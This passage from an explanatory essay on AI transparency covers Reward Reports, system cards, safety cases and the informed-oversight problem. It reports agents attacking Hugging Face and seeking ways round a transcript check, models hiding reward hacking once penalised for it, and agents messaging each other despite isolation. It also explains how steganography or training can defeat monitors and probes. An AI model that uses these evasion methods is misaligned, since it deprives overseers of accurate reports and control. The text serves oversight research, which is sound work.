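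### How much to tell

Mallah's 2017 catalogue for the Future of Life Institute lists report length as a research problem under the heading "Report Sufficiency". All but the most trivial agents process more data and make more decisions than a person could read about. Mallah asks how much to report so that people are "adequately informed but not overwhelmed".

He suggests that a report on a single decision might only need to give the main factors and what would have changed the decision. For the warehouse robot, the main factor would be the spill, and a dry floor would have changed its decision. He would also like the agent to report more when a situation is important, risky or uncertain. Readers could then ask for further detail, if the system had logged it. He compares such logs to an aircraft's black box.

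Letting the agent decide what is important has the same weakness as choosing clips by its Q-values. Suppose the robot makes 20,000 decisions a day and reports those with a state importance above 2. If it learned its routes before the spill, the junction scores only 0.5, so the report leaves it out while the robot is driving through the spill. Adding 20 random decisions to the report would help little, because if the robot passes the junction 50 times a day, the sample has only about a 5% chance of including any of those passes. A wheel sensor that triggers a report after any slip would work better because it doesn't depend on the robot's estimates.

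Too much detail also causes problems, as it did in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, where the analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages. Extra explanation can make decisions worse. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that doctors are more likely to follow an algorithm's incorrect recommendation when a paragraph of reasoning comes with it.

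### Three kinds of feedback

Gilbert and colleagues propose a template, the Reward Report, for documenting systems that keep changing after deployment. They revised the proposal in 2023. It starts from three kinds of feedback, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022) illustrates with a thermostat:

- Control feedback runs from the current state to the action. The thermostat turns on the furnace when the room is cold, and the warehouse robot takes the long route when it detects a spill. The rule itself stays the same.
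- Behavioural feedback runs from experience to the rule. A smart thermostat learns to heat more aggressively in winter, and engineers retrain the robot on last month's deliveries.
- Exogenous feedback runs through the world outside the system. People in a warmer house change how they dress, and other appliances may use more electricity. In the warehouse, cleaners might leave spills for longer because the robots drive around them.

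Exogenous feedback is the hardest to deal with because the reward function usually doesn't include it. If the cleaners' new habit causes a person to slip, the robot loses no reward. Designers can rarely predict such effects, so Gilbert and colleagues want them to record the effects as they appear and revise the design.

Many of these effects start with choices that designers make before training. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper for policymakers, argues that the main risks of reinforcement learning come from how designers specify the task. It identifies four choices: how far ahead the agent plans, what it is rewarded for, what information it receives, and whether several agents learn together. For instance, a self-driving car whose sensors cover only the road surface leaves pedestrians to look after their own safety. Checking each of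 the car's decisions against what its sensors had detected would not reveal that choice.

### The template and its changelog

A Reward Report has six sections. The right-hand column shows possible entries for the warehouse robot:

| Section | What the designers record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact | In service since March, run by the logistics team |
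| Optimisation intent | The goal, the metrics in the reward, other metrics to watch, and known failures | Deliveries and falls are in the reward; near misses with people are not |
| Institutional interface | Whom the system affects, what it explains, and how people can object | Packers and cleaners can report a bad route |
| Implementation | The reward formula, inputs, measurements, algorithm and data | +10 for a delivery, −10 for a fall |
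| Evaluation | Tests before deployment and how well they predict real use | 50 simulated deliveries, none with a person in the way |
| System maintenance | When to revise the report, what triggers an early revision, and a changelog | Every six weeks, or after any injury |

The second section separates performance metrics, which are part of the reward or which designers use to tune the system, from oversight metrics, which people watch but keep out of the reward. Designers have to explain why they kept the oversight metrics out. In Baker and colleagues' experiments, models penalised for flagged reasoning learned to hack without mentioning it. A reader who sees few flags therefore needs to know whether training rewarded the model for keeping the number low.

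Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference from other documentation. Each entry gives the date of a change, the reason for it, and what the designers have learned since the previous version.

They contrast this with model cards, short documents that describe a trained model and its test results. They argue that even a series of cards would not be enough, because a card doesn't record why the designers chose a learning algorithm, what they expected from it, or what evidence would change their minds. Updates can also undo earlier efforts to reduce harm, and the model behind an online service can change while the interface stays the same.

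A developer could fix the last problem by dating its model cards and publishing one with each update. Supplying the missing reasons is harder. Two cards for the warehouse robot might show that falls had decreased and deliveries had slowed, but a reader would not know whether the engineers had raised the penalty for falling or the robot had encountered fewer spills.

### BlenderBot 3

The paper's main example is BlenderBot 3, a 175-billion-parameter chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and intended to improve through user feedback. Gilbert and colleagues compiled the report from public documents and correspondence with Meta's team.

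Users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a thumbs-down brought up a list of complaints such as "off topic" or "rude". Meta planned to use this feedback in training, after a classifier filtered out users who seemed to be deliberately misleading the chatbot. But few people voted. Users gave a thumbs-up to 4% of the largest model's messages and marked 1.15% as off topic. According to the report, people may vote only on exceptionally good or bad messages, so the chatbot could be much worse than the votes suggest, and training on those votes could limit its improvement.

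In tests before release, 46.4% of paid testers rated the largest version knowledgeable, compared with 22.9% for its predecessor, BlenderBot 2. But their conversations lasted only 15 messages, so they may not have seen how the chatbot behaves in long ones. Testers and users also disagreed about why a smaller version's messages were bad, with testers more often calling them off topic and users more often calling them rude.

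The report is less clear about what Meta was optimising. Its second section lists users' votes among the performance metrics, but its fourth says the reward is about minimising safety risk. The report lists the share of unsafe messages as an oversight metric, which by the template's definition should not be part of the reward. Readers can't tell whether training favoured popular messages, safe ones or some combination. The entry on how the reward's components are measured is blank.

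Other entries are mainly open questions. Meta had not announced how often it would retrain the model or how it would weigh users' votes against the labels from paid workers. No event would automatically trigger a review, though the report speculates that a public scandal might. By January 2023 there were no updates to record in the changelog.

These gaps are useful because they give outsiders specific questions to ask Meta. They also show how little an outside author can document alone, because only the developer knows the real reward and the reasons for it. But a developer could leave the same entries blank.

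### Project Flow

Project Flow is a simulator for testing how self-driving cars could smooth traffic. Gilbert and colleagues use it for a hypothetical system at a motorway exit in California, where a neural network recommends accelerations to connected cars to prevent stop-and-go waves. Its reward at time $t$ is

$$r(t) = v_{\text{des}} - |v_{\text{des}} - v(t)| - \alpha\sum_i \max\big[h_{\max} - h_i(t),\,0\big]$$

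Here $v(t)$ is the overall speed of the traffic, and $v_{\text{des}}$ is the desired speed of 25 metres per second. The time gap between car $i$ and the vehicle ahead is $h_i$, the smallest gap without a penalty is $h_{\max}$ = 1 second, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The constant first term rewards the network for each step without a crash, because a crash ends the simulation.

Publishing the formula lets a reader check the priorities. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and one car follows half a second behind another, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.05 = 19.95. Twenty cars following that closely would lower the reward by 1 point in total, the same as slowing all the traffic by 1 metre per second. A safety engineer might well object to that balance, and could do so before the system was used on a road.

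But the formula would not have revealed the main problem in the example, which appears in the changelog:

| Version | Date | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | October 2020 | The system runs only in simulation |
| 0.2 | January 2021 | Real-world trial begins, with a review every six weeks |
| 0.3 | February 2021 | Results are worse than in simulation, so engineers extend the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres |
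| 0.4 | April 2021 | The system holds back diesel vehicles; officials start to track them but leave the reward unchanged |
| 0.5 | May 2021 | Far fewer diesel vehicles use the exit |
| 0.6 | June 2021 | Residents of a neighbouring city complain about diesel vehicles on their streets; officials set up a taskforce |

The reward doesn't mention diesel vehicles, and the residents live outside the 800 metres of road that the system models. This is exogenous feedback, and the changelog helps officials trace it. When the complaints arrive in June, they can look up the entry from April and connect the two. (The report's list of known failures dates the first observation to version 0.3 instead.)

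The example also shows the limits of record-keeping. Officials knew in April that the system was treating diesel vehicles differently, but they did nothing about the cause for ten weeks because they had seen no increase in accidents or complaints from drivers. The report lists triggers for an early review, including any collision or near miss and any "significant" shift in the oversight metrics, but the agencies must agree on what counts as significant. A numerical threshold, such as a 20% fall in diesel traffic, would have made it harder to note the decline in May without acting on it.

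Gilbert and colleagues made up both the problem and the log used to explain it. Their example shows how a changelog could help, but it is not evidence that a real agency would record its changes so candidly.

### Evidence of use

A third example documents MovieLens, a film recommendation site that researchers at the University of Minnesota have run since 1997. Its changelog records real changes to the site. In 2014, for instance, the site stopped requiring new users to rate at least 15 films, because this took them 6.8 minutes on average and 12.6% never finished. The report also gives the formula for ranking films, which weights the predicted rating at 0.9 and recent popularity at 0.1. However, Gilbert and colleagues reconstructed the changelog from a published history of the site, so it doesn't show whether keeping a Reward Report would have changed any decisions.

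There is little evidence that developers have adopted the template. Gilbert and colleagues set up a public collection that others could contribute to, and in 2022 they presented the idea at one workshop and ran another where attendees drafted reports. But all four of their complete examples, including one for DeepMind's MuZero, are demonstrations, and none shows a company using a Reward Report to manage a system in service.

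One likely obstacle is that the people who would have to disclose the most in the template also have the most to lose by doing so. A developer that lists its reward's known failures gives critics and competitors useful material that they wouldn't get if it published only good test results.

### System cards

Developers of language models have instead adopted the system card, which they publish with a new model. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers several things a Reward Report would list as evaluations or oversight metrics, including how well monitors detect misbehaviour, how well the model can control its reasoning, and how often it writes about being graded. OpenAI has already revised the card once, so system cards can change after publication.

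OpenAI argues that greater intelligence explains the drop in Astra's monitorability. Developers could help settle whether this is right by keeping a dated log of changes to the rewards and training environments, and measuring monitorability after each one. If monitorability fell sharply after one change in the reward, that change would be the first thing to investigate. If it fell steadily as the model improved, OpenAI's explanation would look stronger.

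Such a log would need at least four entries for each stage of training:

- what the model was rewarded for, and whether tests, people or another model assigned the reward
- which tasks and tools the training environments contained, and whether any of the tasks were impossible
- which kinds of reward hacking the developer found, and how it changed the reward in response
- which monitors ran, and whether their results affected the reward

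The entry on impossible tasks would matter for cases like the Hugging Face attack, where many agents had concluded they could not solve their tasks in the intended way. That happened in an evaluation, but training on impossible tasks could reward a model for making failure look like success.

### Safety cases

Unlike a Reward Report, which records decisions and observations, a safety case must conclude that the system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers became interested in them.

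Farooq and Iqbal's drones show why the structure helps. Suppose a developer claims that drones controlled by the neural networks will collide in fewer than 1% of missions, and cites a model checker's result of 0.3% for decision trees that copy the networks. This result supports the claim only if the networks behave enough like the trees, and the measured fidelity of 97.9% is far too low to guarantee that. Both figures would look good in a list of test results, but a safety case requires the developer to explain how they are connected, so the reader can see that the argument fails.

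*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to developing models as well as deploying them, and counts design, training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards as development. This matters because a model can do harm before its release. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an internal research model, so a safety case written for a public launch would have come too late.

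A safety case for a training run is harder to write because the finished policy does not yet exist, so nobody can probe it, summarise it or show it to users. The developer has to argue from earlier models, the barriers around the training environment, and its own ability to notice trouble and stop the run in time. But a new model may behave unlike its predecessors, and monitors that worked on the old model may detect less in the new one. The case should therefore include limits that would stop the run, such as a minimum recall for the monitors on planted misbehaviour, and the developer should test them at intervals during training.

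### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes the most relevant duties. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output, and to supply instructions that cover each system's capabilities, limitations and foreseeable risks. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

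The high-risk category includes safety components used in managing road traffic and electricity supply, so a European system like the one in the Project Flow example could fall under these rules. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as these, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

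Neither article requires a provider to disclose a reward function. The Act's annexes on technical documentation come closest, by requiring a description of what a system is "designed to optimise for", both for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Developers of general-purpose models have had this duty since August 2025, but they have to give the documentation to the authorities only on request. The public gets a summary of the training data, which need not mention rewards. The wording also seems to allow a general answer, such as "helpful and harmless responses". An official could not learn from this how a reward model scores a response or what mistakes it makes.

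In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model, but it doesn't specifically require them to disclose rewards. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit this law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework covers models deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

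### Confidentiality and disclosure

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. Rewards and training environments are expensive to design, and a competitor could copy them. People can also exploit a published objective. Mallah warned in 2017 that transparency could let people game an agent's objective function or the function that produces its explanations. If MovieLens were a major commercial site, film studios could use its published formula to work out how many fake ratings would move a film up the list.

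Language models may read what their developers publish. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had read the paper about their benchmark, wrongly assumed that a program would check their transcripts, and looked for ways around this check. Publishing the details of a real monitor could help future models evade it.

Disclosure lets outsiders find problems that developers miss or have little reason to report. Christian and colleagues found that reward models gave very low scores to words for minority groups, and they could search the whole vocabulary only because the models were openly available. People affected by a system may also want to challenge its goal as well as its individual outputs. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues therefore want design choices to be open to third-party audits and court review. They recommend making Reward Reports part of external oversight wherever an algorithm could endanger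 people.

Giving different readers different amounts of detail would resolve much of this conflict. A developer could tell the public what it rewards, which measurements it keeps out of the reward, and when it changed either. Auditors could see the exact formulas, training environments and monitors under a duty of confidentiality. No written formula explains the scores of a learned reward model, so auditors would also need to run the model themselves.

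## Informed oversight: judging an agent that knows more than its overseer

Auditors who can run a reward model and read every formula behind it may still misjudge the agent trained on it, because the agent can have information they lack. Paul Christiano called this the informed oversight problem in a 2016 essay. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) includes it as one of eight research topics.

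Both consider agents that learn to take actions a person would rate highly. The announcement of the second paper, MIRI's *New paper* (2016), lists the topic under "Increasing safety by reducing autonomy". An agent that depends this much on a person's ratings can only be as safe as the ratings are accurate. Taylor and colleagues distinguish the problem from scalable oversight, where it is hard to get enough human feedback. In informed oversight, feedback may be easy to get but wrong, because the system is complex and possibly deceptive.

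### A plagiarised story

Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that learns to write original novels from a collection of human ones. It could copy a novel and disguise the copy with a simple rewriting scheme. A text search would miss the copying, although a person comparing the two books would see it at once. Even a system much less intelligent than its overseer could go undetected this way. Christiano argued that an overseer needs more than greater intelligence, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect.

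Suppose the overseer gives 6 points to an original story, 9 to a polished copy, and 2 to a copy whose source they have found. If they find the source with probability $p$, copying earns on average

$$9(1-p) + 2p = 9 - 7p$$

This is more than 6 whenever $p$ is below 3/7, or about 43%, so an overseer who catches one copy in three still trains the agent to copy.

Taylor and colleagues also give a case where no amount of care would help the overseer. System A draws pictures of cats, and system B has to make sure that A isn't hiding messages to system C in the least significant bits of the image. Those bits should be random. If A encrypts its messages with C's public key, they look random too, and B can't tell them from random bits without C's private key, however intelligent B is.

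### Asking the agent for a report

Christiano suggested training the agent to produce a report along with each action. For a story, the report might list the books it borrows from. The agent would then maximise something like

$$E(a,r) + \lambda\, I(a,r)$$

where $E$ is the overseer's evaluation of the action $a$ after reading the report $r$, $I$ measures how informative the report is, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points to the difficulty that arises when a good explanation lowers the evaluation. If an honest list of sources scores 1 for informativeness and a list that omits the source scores 0, a copied story earns $2 + \lambda$ with the honest list and 9 with the other. Honesty pays only if $\lambda$ is more than 7.

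A large $\lambda$ would solve this if the overseer could measure $I$. But an overseer who can't find the source can't see that the list omits it, so both lists score 1. The copy then earns $9 + \lambda$ and an honestly reported original story earns $6 + \lambda$, so no value of $\lambda$ helps. Taylor and colleagues also point out that nobody knows what form the report should take. A list of books would expose plagiarism but not hidden messages or an offence nobody had thought of.

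In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposes larger penalties where detection is less likely. Suppose the overseer compares each story with one novel drawn at random from a million. If the penalty is 10 million points, the average penalty for copying is 10 points, more than the 3 points the agent gains by it. But over 100,000 stories, the agent has only about a 10% chance of ever receiving the penalty, so the method assumes, as Saunders acknowledges, that the agent can understand the reward scheme without learning it from experience. The method also requires an estimate of how likely detection is, and a set of hints in which at least one would always expose the concealment.

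If approval is the only reward, training favours reports that persuade. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues observed this with maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They rewarded a language model only for convincing a much smaller model that its solutions were correct. Early versions of the smaller model were easy to exploit, and the larger model learned to convince them with solutions that were wrong more than 80% of the time.

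### Reading the agent's computations

The argument for transparency starts from this weakness of reports:

1. A copied story depends on the source novel, so the network must use information about that novel when it writes.
2. The information passes through the network's activations, where an inspector could find it.
3. Training has rewarded the agent's report for persuading the overseer, but it has not rewarded the activations for how they look to an inspector.
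4. An overseer who has this information can give the story the right score.

The argument also applies to the cat pictures. B can't detect the encryption from the finished image, but system A has to do it somewhere in its computation, and B could look for it there.

The overseer needs only what the agent knows about the quality of its action, which is much less than a full account of the network. Even so, the network may not represent this information in a useful form. For example, a network that has memorised a novel can reproduce it the same way it reproduces common phrases, without representing the fact that it is copying. A probe for copied text might then find nothing, and the overseer would have to trace the text back to the training data.

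Finding the information also requires knowing how the agent works. LessWrong's entry on *informed oversight* gives this objection to showing the overseer an agent's thought processes, and describes the need for a method that assumes little about the agent's design. In Sokoban, researchers could read an agent's plans because its memory matched the board square by square, but nobody has a similar way to match an agent's memory to the text of a novel.

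*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* studies models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Linear probes, especially on the middle layers, could usually recover the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. This is some evidence that an overseer could get more accurate information from a model's activations than from its output. But the researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answers, whereas an overseer would need the probe for questions whose answers they didn't know.

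The overseer then has to understand what the inspector finds. In the Ms. Pacman study, people who saw saliency maps did no better than chance at identifying the agent's goal. An overseer checking for plagiarism can't use a report that 40 activations influenced chapter three, but the name of the source novel would be enough.

### Training against the inspection

The agent's activations are free of pressure to persuade only while nobody rewards the agent for what they show. Once an inspection method works, developers will be tempted to use it in training to penalise any activations it flags.

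Suppose two activations in the writing agent have the values 2 and 1, and the next layer adds them. A sum of 3 makes the agent copy. A probe reads only the first activation and flags any value above 1. Training could remove the penalty by changing the values to 0 and 3. The sum is still 3, so the agent still copies, but the probe now reads 0. Training could also remove it by changing the values to 0 and 1, so that the agent stops copying. The probe reads 0 in both cases, so the developer can't tell from it which change took place.

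Which change happens depends on how easily training can reach each one and how much reward each earns. Copying scores better than original writing here, so the change that keeps the copying earns more reward. This happened in OpenAI's experiments with penalised reasoning text, where models still hacked their rewards but no longer wrote about it. Activations may be harder to disguise than text because the network must still use the information, but a detector reads only some of the places where the network could store it.

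Using an inspection to choose between finished agents is safer than using it as a reward. Suppose half of all training runs produce an agent that copies, and the inspection catches 90% of these and never flags an honest agent. Of 1,000 agents, 500 honest ones and 50 copiers pass. A developer who discards every flagged agent and picks one of the rest has about a 9% chance of picking a copier, down from 50%. This estimate no longer holds if the developer adjusts the training after every failure until an agent passes, because the adjustments become a slow search for agents that the inspection misses.

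Developers could keep a second inspection method out of training and selection, and use it only to check the resulting agent. It would have to detect copying in a different way from the first method, or it would miss the same agents. If an agent fails this check and developers change the training in response, they have started to train against the second method too.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

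Developers could try to train a model to report what it knows, instead of inspecting it from outside. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores this with the example of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. One part of its AI, the predictor, takes a possible series of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show that it is still there. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow have represented the tampering.

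The developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would get a perfect score:

- The direct translator converts what the predictor has represented into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

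Their answers differ only when the tampering would fool a person, and the training data contains no such cases. If people mislabel some cases, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

This problem also affects transparency, because a probe trained on people's labels is a kind of reporter. Although it reads the activations directly, it may have learned to detect whether a person would think the diamond is there. Christiano and colleagues expect interpretability to work where a single neuron represents the diamond. It is harder where a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated pattern of activations, and researchers who search for such a pattern could easily invent the structure they were looking for.

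Christiano and colleagues then consider penalties that might make training prefer the direct translator, and look for a way that each could fail:

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the direct translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | With a large enough predictor, translation becomes more complex than that model |
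| Computation time | The direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | Human reasoning about the training cases may be cheap to imitate |
| Relying on late stages of the prediction | The human simulator needs the finished video | It may be clear early on that no person will notice the theft |
| Inconsistent answers in similar cases | The human simulator reports tampering only when it is visible | A reporter could learn to look consistent |

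"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects a strategy if there is one plausible case where it fails. This standard is demanding, and it leaves open how often the failures would occur in practice. In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution meeting it exists. For practical use, the paper suggests training several different reporters and treating an action as suspect if any of them reports tampering. Five reporters that each catch 40% of cases independently would together catch about 92%, but if all five are human simulators, they miss the same cases.

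Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of this argument into a theorem. They model an agent and its environment as a causal diagram in which some variables are latent, meaning that the developers can't observe them. The training reward can depend only on the observed variables. An agent is "robustly capable" if it chooses the best policy for that reward under every change in the environment, and honest if it reports its own beliefs.

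Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. Suppose the developers have no sunshine readings and judge its answers about sunshine from the temperature. These judgements are always right during training. Later the thermometer sticks at a high reading, and the agent can tell. An honest agent would answer "cloudy", while one that predicts the developers' judgement would answer "sunny". Both did equally well in training, so a training method that considers only behaviour may produce either one. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no such method can guarantee an honest agent, even with perfect feedback during training.

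The theorem is weaker than the title sounds. The theorem rules out certainty but gives no estimate of how likely a dishonest agent is. It also applies only to methods that depend on behaviour alone, so a method that uses the network's internal computations could still work, if someone can find one that avoids the failures in the table.

### Debate

Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, depends less on transparency. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides which is right. One debater has to find the flaw in the other's answer and the judge has to be able to recognise it, but nobody has to read a network's activations.

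This works well for the plagiarised story. An opponent that knows the source can name it, and the judge can then compare the two books. It doesn't work for the encrypted messages, because an opponent without the private key can't show that the bits aren't random.

Kirchner and colleagues summarise mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates between people did not make time-limited judges more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that human judges did better with a debate than with one adviser who argued for the right answer only half the time. In 2024, Khan and colleagues trained language models only to be persuasive, without giving them the right answers, and found that the models' debates helped both people and weaker models to judge.

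Most of these experiments used questions about a short story, and the debaters supported their answers mainly with verified quotations from it. The debaters' advantage came from having information the judge lacked, not from reasoning better. A judge can check a quotation without any expertise, but may not be able to follow reasoning that takes more skill than they have.

Christiano and colleagues argue that debate would be insufficient even at its best, because debaters can share only knowledge that they can discover and explain. Training may give the SmartVault's predictor some knowledge of physics that would take far more computation to discover and explain. A plan that relied on this knowledge could then fool the judge and both debaters.

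### Provers and verifiers

Kirchner and colleagues tried to make a strong model's answers easier for a weaker one to check. They used language models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems with known answers. The stronger model, the prover, writes solutions, and the weaker one, the verifier, scores how convincing they are. Training goes through several rounds:

1. Train a verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier provers.
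2. Train the prover in two roles. As the "helpful" prover, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As the "sneaky" prover, it earns them for incorrect solutions that do.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

If $V'$ is the verifier's score minus the average score for that problem and role, the reward that worked best was

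$$R = \begin{cases} +V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

So for a correct solution with $V' = 2$, the helpful prover gains 2 points and the sneaky prover loses 2. Either prover loses 1 point for an unconvincing solution, whether or not it is correct.

For comparison, they trained another prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately and more slowly than the original model's solutions. With the helpful prover, people's accuracy and speed improved from round to round. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and much more often correct. They were still correct less often than those of the prover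 trained only for accuracy, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

Encouragingly, solutions written for a small model also became easier for people to check. But in a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues say may have been flawed, the sneaky prover's errors became harder for people to spot. Training worked with verifiers that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth, and a verifier equal to the prover did not get harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

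The method needs known answers to train the verifier and reward the prover, and nobody has them for the plagiarised story. It also makes the solution checkable without revealing how the model found it. This hardly matters for a maths problem, because a valid proof is valid however the prover found it, but it matters for a story, which can be excellent and still be plagiarised.

A weaker overseer can also do well if a stronger model happens to write down its intentions. OpenAI's weaker monitor did well this way until training penalised the models for what they wrote.

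### Testing behaviour and limiting actions

Sceptics can reasonably doubt that this is the best use of an overseer's time. Behavioural tests have often been more dependable than inspection. Moving the coin exposed the CoinRun agent's wrong goal, while its value network was misleading. Researchers still only partly understand even the small Sokoban agent. An engineer can cap the warehouse robot's speed so that a slip does no harm. The cap works whatever the robot has learned about spills, and a speed limiter is much easier to check than a neural network.

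This view seems right for many agents in use today, but it works less well when people can't judge the result of a test. Running the writing agent on 1,000 new prompts would produce 1,000 stories whose sources the overseer can't find. Christiano and colleagues accept that more cameras and more attentive evaluators would make the SmartVault safer, but they expect sufficiently sophisticated plans to get past them. They also think it is dangerous to rely on adding sensors faster than an AI finds ways around them. Developers could refuse to build systems that choose plans nobody understands, but Christiano and colleagues fear that some will build them anyway because they are so useful.

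Limits can also fail. OpenAI had meant to isolate some agents from one another, but they exchanged messages and attacked Hugging Face. Even a limit that works protects people only from what an agent does beyond its task. A publisher can cut the writing agent off from the internet, but this doesn't prevent the harm of a plagiarised story, because the story is what the publisher asked for.

Even an unreliable inspection can help with this. If a probe or a trace through the training data suggests a source, the overseer can get the book and compare the two texts. A match is proof that doesn't depend on the probe or trace, and a false lead wastes only an hour of reading. This works for plagiarism because the source is hard to find but easy to check. It would not work for a plan whose flaw the overseer couldn't recognise even after it was pointed out.
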